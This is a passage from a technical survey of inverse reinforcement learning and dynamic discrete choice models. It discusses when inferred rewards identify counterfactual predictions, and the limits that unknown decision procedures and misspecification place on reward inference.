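These predictions do depend on the discount factor. An observer who assumed $\beta=0$ could fit the old log perfectly, but she would predict replacement rates of 29.2% and 62.2%. She would account for the payment making replacement more attractive today, but not for how it changes the future value of a good machine. Worn machines are replaced more often, so they bring in more payments, and the advantage of having a good machine falls from 0.916 to 0.752. An operator who looks ahead therefore has less reason to want a new machine than before.

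The 0.5 is measured in units of the shock scale. To convert a government payment of 500 dollars into these units, the observer has to know how much a dollar matters to the operator. She could learn this from past changes in the price of machines, but not from a log in which no price changed.

### Machines that wear faster

Now suppose that the payments stay as they were, but every good machine that is kept wears out within one period. The operator knows this. We have already met this workshop as a second source of data, and the true reward gives replacement rates of 23.0% and 44.1%. This time the observer has only the log from the original workshop, and the rewards that fit it disagree:

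| Reward inferred from the original log | Replaces good | Replaces worn |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 23.0% | 44.1% |
| Altered by a potential of 0 for good, 1 for worn | 19.7% | 50.5% |
| Log of the choice probabilities | 20.0% | 50.0% |

With the true reward, faster wear makes the operator replace worn machines less often, because a new machine won't last as long. With the altered reward, the operator replaces them slightly more often. The log-policy reward predicts no change, as it would for any transition law.

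The altered reward is wrong under the new transitions because its potential was matched to the old ones. It subtracts 0.45 for keeping a good machine, to offset the extra 1 that a worn machine would bring next period. That was the right amount when the chance of wear was one half. Now that the machine always wears out, the reward should subtract 0.9, so it is 0.45 too high for keeping a good machine.

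Changing the discount factor causes the same trouble, because it also changes what the advance charge should be.

### The condition for a prediction to be identified

Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki, and independently Norets and Tang, had shown that the ambiguity doesn't affect predictions about known payments but generally does affect predictions about changes in transitions. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, found the necessary and sufficient condition for predictions about almost any change to be unaffected. Their proof uses the implicit function theorem, but for the changes economists usually study, we can derive the condition from potentials.

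Write $r_a$ for the list of rewards for action $a$, one per state, and let a tilde mark everything in the new environment. Suppose the change turns $r_a$ into

$$\tilde r_a=G_ar_a+c_a,$$

where the observer knows the matrix $G_a$ and the payments $c_a$. A payment has $G_a=I$, and a 10% increase has $G_a=1.1\,I$. If the observer starts from $r_h$ instead of $r$, her new reward differs by $G_a(I-\beta P_a)h$. This leaves the new behaviour unchanged exactly when it comes from some potential $k$ in the new environment:

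$$G_a(I-\beta P_a)h=(I-\tilde\beta\tilde P_a)k\qquad\text{for every action } a.$$

The prediction is identified if such a $k$ exists for every $h$. Solving for $k$ with the reference action 0 and substituting it into the equations for the other actions gives Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues's condition:

$$G_aA_a=\tilde A_aG_0,\qquad A_a=(I-\beta P_a)(I-\beta P_0)^{-1}.$$

The observer can check this condition before estimating any reward, since it depends only on the discount factors, the transition probabilities and the change itself. If the change is nonlinear, the matrices $G_a$ become derivatives and the condition has to hold at every reward that fits the log, which is much harder to satisfy.

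The gain or loss in value needs more. The old values differ by $h$ and the new ones by $k$, so the change in value differs by $k-h$. If behaviour is identified, the change in value is identified exactly when $k=h$, which means that

$$G_0=(I-\tilde\beta\tilde P_0)(I-\beta P_0)^{-1}.$$

For example, suppose every reward in the workshop doubles. Then $k=2h$, so behaviour is identified, and the observer can predict that the operator will replace 7% of good machines and 57% of worn ones. But the observer cannot tell how much the operator will gain, because the doubling is worth 9.7 to an operator with a worn machine under the true reward and 10.7 under the altered reward.

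Here is how the condition sorts some common kinds of change, with examples that Kalouptsidi and colleagues collected from applied work:

| Change | Example | Behaviour | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known payment | A tuition subsidy | Identified | Identified |
| Removal of an action, with other transitions unchanged | No doctor's visits in the first days of an illness | Identified | Identified |
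| Percentage change in the reward of one action | A subsidy for a share of firms' entry costs | Not identified | Not identified |
| One group's reward for one action replaced by another group's | Dentists' entry costs in shortage areas set to those elsewhere | Not identified | Not identified |
| New transition law | More volatile demand for concrete | Identified only if $\tilde A_a=A_a$ | Not identified |

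These verdicts assume that the reward can take any form. A formula may rescue some of the predictions, as we'll see.

If an action is removed, the prediction is still identified because the potential cancels for the actions that remain. For example, if a new rule forbids replacing good machines, every reward that fits the log implies that the operator will replace 45% of worn ones. Adding an action is harder because the observer has to specify its reward and transitions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the prediction is then identified only if the new action's reward and transitions combine those of existing actions in a particular way.

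In the workshop, a 10% bonus on what the operator earns by replacing a worn machine changes nothing if replacing earns 0, but adds 0.1 if it earns 1. Percentage changes cause the same problem in Rust's bus study, where he used his estimates to predict how often the company would replace engines at different replacement costs. The prediction is identified if the cost rises by a known amount, but if it rises by a percentage, say because mechanics' wages go up, the prediction is identified only if we accept his assumption that replacement costs the same at every mileage.

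### A subsidy for entering a market

The errors can be very large. In the working-paper version of *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2015) simulate a monopolist who decides each period whether to be in a market. Entering costs 9 and leaving earns a scrap value of 10. While in the market, the firm pays a fixed cost and earns a profit that depends on whether demand is high, medium or low.

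An analyst who sees the firm's choices and knows its profits before the fixed cost still needs one more assumption. Economists usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero, and both versions fit the choices perfectly. The government then offers to pay 10% of the entry cost.

| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
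| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entering when demand is low (73.0% before) | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Chance of staying when demand is medium (80.9% before) | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
| Gain to a firm outside the market when demand is low | 5.54 | −0.30 | 89.76 |

If the analyst assumes that the firm earns nothing by leaving, entering looks less attractive, so she has to infer a negative entry cost to explain why the firm enters so often. A subsidy of ten per cent of the entry cost then becomes a tax, and she gets the direction of every effect wrong. If she sets the fixed cost to zero instead, she infers a huge entry cost and scrap value. In her model, the subsidy then makes it profitable to enter, leave and enter again.

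The figures imply a discount factor of 0.95, and the two wrong models again differ from the true one by potentials, here −10 and 110 for being in the market. All three models correctly predict the effect of a flat subsidy of 0.9, which is 10% of the true entry cost.

All three also make the same prediction when demand starts to move differently, even though this changes the transition law. The analyst knows the profit at each level of demand, so the remaining potentials depend only on whether the firm is in the market. The firm's choice alone determines this, so the advance charge for the potential stays correct after the change.

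Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove this for a formula that many applied studies use, in which the reward is the sum of a part that responds to outside conditions and a part that depends on the agent's own past choices. If outside conditions vary enough, the observer can identify how the reward responds to them, but not the second part. The ambiguity therefore does not affect many published predictions about volatile prices or demand, provided the formula is right.

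### Crops, land prices and a fertiliser tax

The second application uses real data on American farmland. Each year, the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops. The reward depends on expected crop returns and on how long the field has been out of crops, because uncultivated land takes work to clear but a year of rest can restore the soil. The data cover 515 counties from 2010 to 2013, and coverage of 132 of these starts in 2008.

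Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated the rewards in two ways. The first follows an earlier study by Scott, treating not planting as the anchor action and setting its reward, apart from returns, to zero. The second uses farmland sale prices instead of an anchor. If the price of a field measures its value to the owner, it determines $V$ and leaves no potential to choose.

With the anchor, planting appears to cost \$722 an acre on a field that had crops the year before, and \$2,584 after a year without them. This would mean that resting a field makes it much more expensive to plant. With land prices instead, the costs are \$1,229 and \$1,119, so resting the field slightly lowers the cost. The data reject the anchor, but this test relies on land prices being a good measure of value.

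They then used both sets of estimates to make two predictions. The first was how much cropland would eventually expand if crop returns rose permanently by 10%. Both sets gave an elasticity of 0.57, or about 5.7% more cropland. The two results had to match because the change affects only the part of the reward that the choices identify.

The second was the effect of a fertiliser tax, which they represented as a cost equal to 10% of what an owner saves by resting a field for a year. Predicted cropland rises by 32% with the anchor but falls by 16% with land prices. (The table labels the figures, 0.32 and −0.16, as percentage changes, but the text gives the first as 32%.) In the anchored estimates, resting a field has a negative benefit, so the tax becomes a subsidy. An analyst could not have detected this problem from the planting decisions alone.

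### Bounds instead of a single answer

When a prediction isn't identified, the observer can still report every answer that fits the log, using a method that Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) give in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Without further assumptions, the set of possible predictions has dimension equal to the rank of a matrix that she can compute from the transitions and the proposed change. If the rank is zero, only one prediction is possible. When only the transitions change, the matrix stacks the differences $A_a-\tilde A_a$ for the actions other than the reference action.

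For the workshop with faster wear, the rank is 1, so the possible pairs of replacement rates lie on a curve. Depending on the potential, the operator could replace almost all good machines or almost none.

A mild assumption makes the curve much shorter. Suppose the observer doesn't know what replacing earns, but knows that the supplier's allowance is larger for a good machine than for a worn one, by at most 1. She can then predict that the operator will replace between 23.0% and 26.4% of good machines and between 37.7% and 44.1% of worn ones. She can conclude that faster wear will make the operator replace more good machines and fewer worn ones, which she couldn't conclude from the anchor-free log.

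If the observer wants a single number, such as the average gain from a subsidy, the possible answers form an interval. She can find its ends by computing the largest and smallest values consistent with the log and her assumptions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also give confidence sets that account for the log being finite. The sets are smaller for changes that affect only a few rewards. If a change affects $L$ rewards, the set has at most $L$ dimensions, however many states there are.

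They applied the method to a study of exporters by Das, Roberts and Tybout (2007), which compared three kinds of subsidy. That study found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising the cost of entering export markets the lowest. It assumed, among other things, that firms earn no scrap value when they stop exporting. The ranking still holds under weaker assumptions, but only if the scrap value is the same in every state. If it can vary, entry subsidies may be the best of the three. This seems more useful to a government than the original ranking because it shows the need to find out whether exporters' scrap value varies across states.

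### Comparing policies without knowing the reward

The observer may also want to compare policies by how much reward they would earn the agent. A potential adds the same amount to every policy's value from a given starting point, so van der Laan and colleagues can use the log-policy reward for these comparisons. This works only with the agent's own discount factor and the original transitions.

They also show how to correct the bias that flexible machine-learning estimates introduce. In simulations with 10,000 histories, the correction cut the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent who adapts to new conditions. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 97% of the time for the fixed policy and 94% of the time for the adapting agent.

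They then reanalysed two classic datasets to predict what would happen if one action were unavailable. The first covers 731 episodes of illness among employed people in 1987, who decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. If they couldn't see a doctor in the first three days, the expected number of visits, discounted over time, would fall by about 0.22 per episode. The second follows the contraceptive choices of 2,104 couples in the 1970s. Without sterilisation, most of the couples who would have chosen it would use temporary contraception instead, and the estimated change in births is close to zero.

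In both cases, the estimated value of the agent's policy goes up by about 0.38 when the option disappears, with a discount factor of 0.95. The estimates count the reward $r$ but leave out the shocks, and people often choose an otherwise unattractive option because a shock favours it. The increase therefore doesn't mean that patients are better off when they can't see a doctor.

In the workshop, forbidding the operator to replace good machines raises the expected total of $r$ by 1.32, starting from a good machine, because the operator can no longer give up 1.799 for the sake of a shock. But the expected total including the shocks falls by 1.20. Both numbers are identified, and on the economists' reading of the shocks, the loss is the measure of welfare. If the agent is a robot that randomises only because its designers told it to, they may care about the gain instead.

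### Using a reward where it was learned

If the environment doesn't change, the observer can predict behaviour from the choice probabilities in the log, without inferring a reward. An inferred reward may still help when there are too many states to observe each one often enough, and in that case the ambiguity doesn't make the predictions worse.

The Google Maps study is of this kind. Rawat and Rust call it the largest published real-world application of IRL they know of. Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The reward reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Using it to recommend routes improved their quality by 16–24%.

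If we treat a trip as a series of moves with certain outcomes and no discounting, a potential adds the same amount, $h(\text{origin})-h(\text{destination})$, to every route between two places, so the best route to recommend stays the same. This holds even for places that nobody in the data travelled between. The improvement therefore shows that the inferred reward ranks routes well, but not that it is the travellers' true reward.

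Closing a road is also harmless, since it only removes an action. Opening one is riskier because the rewards of the old roads may include a potential, and a reward for the new road based on its length and hills wouldn't include the matching amount.

### Training a machine to pursue the reward elsewhere

Robot designers use IRL because, as Rawat and Rust note, it's hard to write down a reward for a task such as cleaning a table. The designers hope a robot that has learned the reward will also behave well in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

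In the original workshop, a robot without shocks can safely maximise any reward in the class. It will keep good machines and replace worn ones, just as it would with the true reward.

In a workshop whose supplier delivers only worn machines, the robot will eventually have a worn machine and never get a good one again. Under the true reward, it should keep the worn machine and earn 0.825 in every period, for a total value of 8.25. But if the designers inferred the reward altered by a potential of 1 for worn machines, replacing a worn machine earns 1 and keeping it earns 0.925. The robot then replaces one worn machine with another forever, and its true reward is 0.

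The robot is correct about its own reward. In the original workshop, replacing a worn machine earned the operator an extra 1 but left a good machine, so the operator lost the extra 1 in the next period. Here the next machine is also worn, so the robot collects the 1 each time it replaces one.

Of the other rewards we compared earlier, only the one that anchors replacing at 0 does better, because it happens to be the true reward. Anchoring keeping at 0 also makes the robot replace forever, and the log-policy reward makes it indifferent between keeping and replacing a worn machine.

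A wrong reward is more dangerous when given to a robot than when used in a forecast, because the robot will pursue it. An economist who predicts the wrong replacement rate doesn't change the rewards people pursue, and she can correct her prediction by comparing it with what they do.

Demonstrations from several environments can reduce the risk, as they did in Rolland and colleagues' windy grid. But if the new environment differs in a way that no demonstration covers, as with the supplier of worn machines, designers need other evidence about the reward, such as a known payoff or a person's judgement of what the machine is doing.

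## When the agent's way of deciding is also unknown

Rawat and Rust note in their survey that both fields assume the agent maximises expected reward. Even when the operator had false beliefs or little patience, they chose the plan that was best given those beliefs and that patience. Real people also forget, procrastinate and misjudge, so we now add a fourth unknown, the decision procedure, which is a map $\Psi$ from rewards to policies. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and the environment, and looks for a pair $(\Psi,r)$ with $\Psi(r)=\pi$.

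### Three operators behind one log

Without shocks, the operator keeps every good machine and replaces every worn one. A maximiser with the producer's reward does this, but so does a minimiser with the producer's reward reversed. The minimiser gets −1.799 for keeping a good machine, −0.825 for keeping a worn one and 0 for replacing either, and looks for the plan with the lowest total. It makes the same choices because

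$$\min_\pi E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\beta^t\big(-r(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]=-\max_\pi E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\beta^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the same policy achieves both. If we add shocks and reverse their sign too, the minimiser has the same choice probabilities as the original operator. A third operator follows the same rule whatever the reward, so any reward fits.

If the observer picks the pair with the minimiser and builds a robot to maximise that pair's reward, the robot will replace every machine in every period. Its true total will then be 0, the lowest any plan can reach, compared with 12.41 for the producer starting from a good machine.

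A second workshop helped the observer to rule out potentials, but it can't rule out the minimiser, because the equation above holds for every transition law. A payment can rule out the minimiser only if the observer knows that the operator counts it as a gain. If the government pays 0.5 per replacement, a maximiser replaces more machines, as we saw, while a minimiser who counts the payment as a gain of 0.5 replaces fewer, 14.0% of good ones and 41.2% of worn ones. But a minimiser who counts it as a loss of 0.5 behaves exactly like the maximiser.

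### Why simple explanations may not be the true ones

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a general argument. They start from the fact that, for any reward and any policy, some decision procedure maps the reward to the policy, since a procedure can ignore the reward and always return that policy. The policy may cover every situation the agent could meet, so watching the agent in more environments doesn't help identify the reward.

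Scientists usually deal with this kind of freedom by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits, and add a line that applies the procedure to the reward. The program now outputs the policy $\pi$, and a few more lines can turn $\pi$ into any of these pairs:

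- an agent that follows $\pi$ whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- an agent that takes whichever action pays most now, with a reward of 1 for following $\pi$ and 0 otherwise;
- an agent that takes whichever action pays least now, with a reward of −1 for following $\pi$ and 0 otherwise.

If the extra lines have length at most $c$, all three pairs are within $c$ of the simplest possible. By the same reasoning, reversing both the procedure and the reward of any pair changes its length by at most $c$, so reversing the true pair gives one of about the same complexity.

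The last step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than these artificial ones. They give several reasons for it. Describing someone's biases takes a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds. Finally, nobody has found a simple way to separate a person's goals from their mistakes, despite centuries of trying.

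The argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the extra lines are short. This assumption seems mild, since reversing a sign or finding a maximum takes very little code in ordinary languages.

The conjecture is much less secure. It depends on whether something simpler than the true pair produces the same behaviour, not on whether the true pair is complex. If people act by applying a biased procedure to a reward, the shortest program for their behaviour may do the same. The artificial pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, because they contain it. Reasoning similar to the conjecture's would also count against physics, where we could describe the whole history of the universe as an initial condition and add a law that does nothing.

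One reply is that the true pair of procedure and reward distinguishes mistakes from other choices, which takes information beyond the behaviour itself. But if the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the procedure and the reward as separate parts, that information adds no length. Whether it does depends on how brains work, and they may not have separate parts for the two.

The problem of the opposite pair remains even if the conjecture is false, because the argument doesn't guarantee that the true pair is shorter than its opposite. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of code halves a hypothesis's probability, so if the two pairs differed by ten bits, the observer would favour the shorter one by about a thousand to one, whether or not it is the true one. Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the wider problem either, because the agent that ignores its reward needs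 no more computing time than the policy itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about each other's goals, so people must already share some such assumptions.

### Learning the procedure along with the reward

The observer can begin to learn how the agent decides if she knows the reward in at least one task. Suppose the workshop's accounts show that keeping a good machine earns 1.799. A minimiser would then replace every machine, so the observer can use the log to rule out minimising. If the operator decides in the same way elsewhere, the observer can use what she has learned about the procedure to infer unknown rewards. The tennis study relied on a known reward in a similar way.

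Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this approach and an alternative. Both assume that the agent plans the same way in similar environments, and the alternative adds only the assumption that the agent is close to optimal. They used simulated demonstrators on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. One demonstrator was optimal, two were present-biased, one was short-sighted, and two misjudged the chance of slipping sideways. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

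A neural network learned each demonstrator's procedure from 8,000 demonstrations. In the first method, the rewards for 7,000 of these were known, and the network used what it learned from them to infer the other 1,000. In the second, no rewards were known. The network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and then adjusted the procedure and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on a fixed assumption about the demonstrator. They then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much true reward the plan earned:

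| How the network treated the procedure | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it with the rewards, starting from an optimal agent | 86.4% |
| Assumed a noisily rational agent | 79.7% |
| Assumed an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Learned it with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without some assumption about rationality, the network could fit the demonstrations and still learn nothing useful about the rewards.

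However, using a neural network lowered performance. When the demonstrator really was optimal, a nearly exact planner earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the first learning method and 88.5% for the second. (The text gives the second figure as 86.2%, but the results table lists that for a different version of the method.) The planner also beat both learning methods on all five biased demonstrators without noise, even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal. But it did very badly on some of the noisy ones, earning only 8.7% when the demonstrator was optimal apart from noise. In these grids, then, treating noise as intentional could reduce reward far more than ignoring a bias.

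We should be careful about applying these results to people. The grids were simple, and Shah and colleagues admit that it's a strong assumption that someone has the same biases in many tasks.

If the observer does know the bias, it needn't make rewards harder to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that some biases make inference easier, and that wrongly assuming noisy rationality did much more harm than the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes they can see both will conclude that the distant one isn't much better.

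### Evidence beyond behaviour

The observer might also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. Her call fits two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that she probably will, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens.

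If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first have to know what each variable stands for, and the equivalent is much harder to work out for a brain. We could instead watch Alice play when she knows Bob's hand, but to learn anything from that, we have to assume she uses the knowledge sensibly.

Asking Alice what she wants has similar problems. Her answer is also behaviour, and to learn from it we have to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values.

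A request can still be useful if it has a known effect on how someone decides. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks a person for extra demonstrations that focus on particular features of a task. The method assumes that the person's reward stays the same but that they take more care over those features than over the rest. If the person does what the robot asked, the observer knows something about how they decide.

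### When the assumed procedure is slightly wrong

Most observers assume a decision procedure, and small differences between assumptions can matter. Many IRL methods assume Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational agent follows the logit formula, but calculates each $Q$ as if it would always take the best action in future. Our operator takes future shocks into account. If the observer assumes the operator is Boltzmann-rational, with replacing still anchored at 0, they infer values of 13.86 for a good machine and 12.48 for a worn one. The inferred rewards for keeping them are then 2.010 and 1.248, instead of 1.799 and 0.825.

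In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mistakes about how the agent decides are harmless. Under the weaker of their two standards, a mistake is harmless if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward. Under the stronger, the inferred reward must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

| Assumed procedure | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
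|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | The agent tries every action and takes the best ones most often, but isn't Boltzmann-rational | Wrong amount of noise |
| Entropy bonus | No simple description | Wrong weight on entropy |

None of these procedures tolerates a wrong discount factor or transition law under either standard. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. Two years earlier, they had presumed that it would give one. They measured the distance between two rewards after removing potentials and differences of scale, so that it is 0 when the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when the rewards are exact opposites. However small the error in the discount factor, the procedures can't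 guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, unless actions have no effect on the next state. The same is true of the transition law.

We can see why in the workshop. Suppose the observer assumes $\beta=0.89$ instead of 0.9. With the reward for replacing anchored at 0, she infers rewards of 1.794 for keeping a good machine and 0.816 for keeping a worn one, which are almost right. But she could also add a potential of 50 for worn machines and fit the log just as well. This potential would be harmless if $\beta$ were 0.89, but at the true value of 0.9 it adds a bonus of $0.01\times50=0.5$ for having a worn machine next period. A robot that maximises this reward with the true discount factor keeps every worn machine. Starting from a worn machine, it earns a total true reward of 8.25 instead of 11.17.

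Small errors in the choice probabilities, which any finite record contains, can be even worse. An operator who earns 0.02 for keeping a good machine and 0 for everything else replaces 49.6% of good machines and 50.3% of worn ones. If keeping a good machine earns −0.02 instead, the figures are 50.4% and 49.7%. An error of less than one percentage point can therefore make one reward look like the other, although they are exact opposites. Skalse and Abate prove that every procedure in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this problem.

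These are worst cases, which arise only when the potential is large or the agent hardly cares what happens. An observer with good reason to exclude both is much safer. Skalse and Abate therefore suggest restricting the possible rewards, but warn that the true reward must remain among them.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also found that small, carefully chosen biases could cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they identified conditions under which this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that one condition, a unique best-fitting reward, usually fails, and that it's unclear how often another holds. They also object to measuring the error in the reward by the plain distance between the two lists of rewards,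 a measure by which our 0.02 and −0.02 are very close.

The agent's procedure may also change as it learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers "no-regret" learners, whose average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks to zero. Such a learner's choices needn't reveal how it ranks the worse options, so the observer can't generally recover the full reward. If the learner is Boltzmann-rational, its mistakes do carry this information, and the paper gives a bound on the error that depends on how often the learner visited each state.

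### Attitudes to risk

So far, every agent has treated a gamble as worth its expected total reward, but people often prefer a smaller, certain amount. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model this with an agent who maximises

$$E_\pi\left[U\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)\right)\right]$$

over a fixed number of periods $T$, without discounting. The observer knows the reward, which lies between 0 and 1 in each period, and wants to find the utility function $U$. It is continuous and strictly increasing, with $U(0)=0$ and $U(T)=T$ to fix its zero point and unit. A straight line means that the agent is neutral towards risk. If the curve flattens as the total grows, the agent avoids risk, and if it steepens, the agent seeks it.

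When the outcomes of actions are certain, $U$ has no effect on behaviour, because an increasing function doesn't change which total is largest. When outcomes are uncertain, the best action may depend on how much the agent has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people with nothing in hand to take a guaranteed €50 over a gamble between €150 and nothing, but to take the gamble if they already have €1,000. To explain this, the observer must track the running total as well as the ordinary state.

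Behaviour in one environment is usually consistent with many utility functions. Suppose that $T=2$ and that an operator who has earned nothing in the first period chooses a certain 0.5 over an even chance of 1 or 0. The observer learns only that $U(0.5)$ is at least half of $U(1)$. Lazzati and Metelli give cases in which two utility functions fit the same behaviour but have no optimal policy in common once the transitions or rewards change. In another case, a policy that is almost optimal under one function is far from optimal under the other.

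If the observer knows the optimal policies for every possible transition law and reward, only one $U$ fits, provided that there are at least three states, two actions and two periods. Three choices show how this works. As in Amin and Singh's experiments, the observer adjusts each gamble to the point of indifference, here against a certain total:

$$\begin{aligned}U(0.5)&=0.6\,U(1)+0.4\,U(0),\\ U(1.5)&=0.6\,U(2)+0.4\,U(1),\\ U(1)&=\tfrac23U(1.5)+\tfrac13U(0.5).\end{aligned}$$

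Since $U(0)=0$ and $U(2)=2$, the solution is $U(0.5)=0.9$, $U(1)=1.5$ and $U(1.5)=1.8$. This operator avoids risk and prefers a certain total of 1 to a 70% chance of 2. The observer can use similar gambles to find $U$ for any other total.

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-period problem with monetary rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned, which the usual IRL models don't allow. But the researchers asked for an answer at each level of earnings, which may have encouraged people to vary their answers. The result also doesn't show that those ten were maximising the expected value of any $U$.

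Lazzati and Metelli leave open how to recover the reward and the utility function together. Even an observer who knew both would have to decide whether to correct for the operator's caution or imitate it. Shah and colleagues list risk aversion among the biases that a machine should correct for, whereas Lazzati and Metelli want a machine to be able to imitate it. An operator who turns down a 70% chance of a reward of 2 for a certain reward of 1 may be making a mistake or may prefer certainty, and the choice would look the same. A robot acting for this operator would take the gamble in the first case and refuse it in the second.
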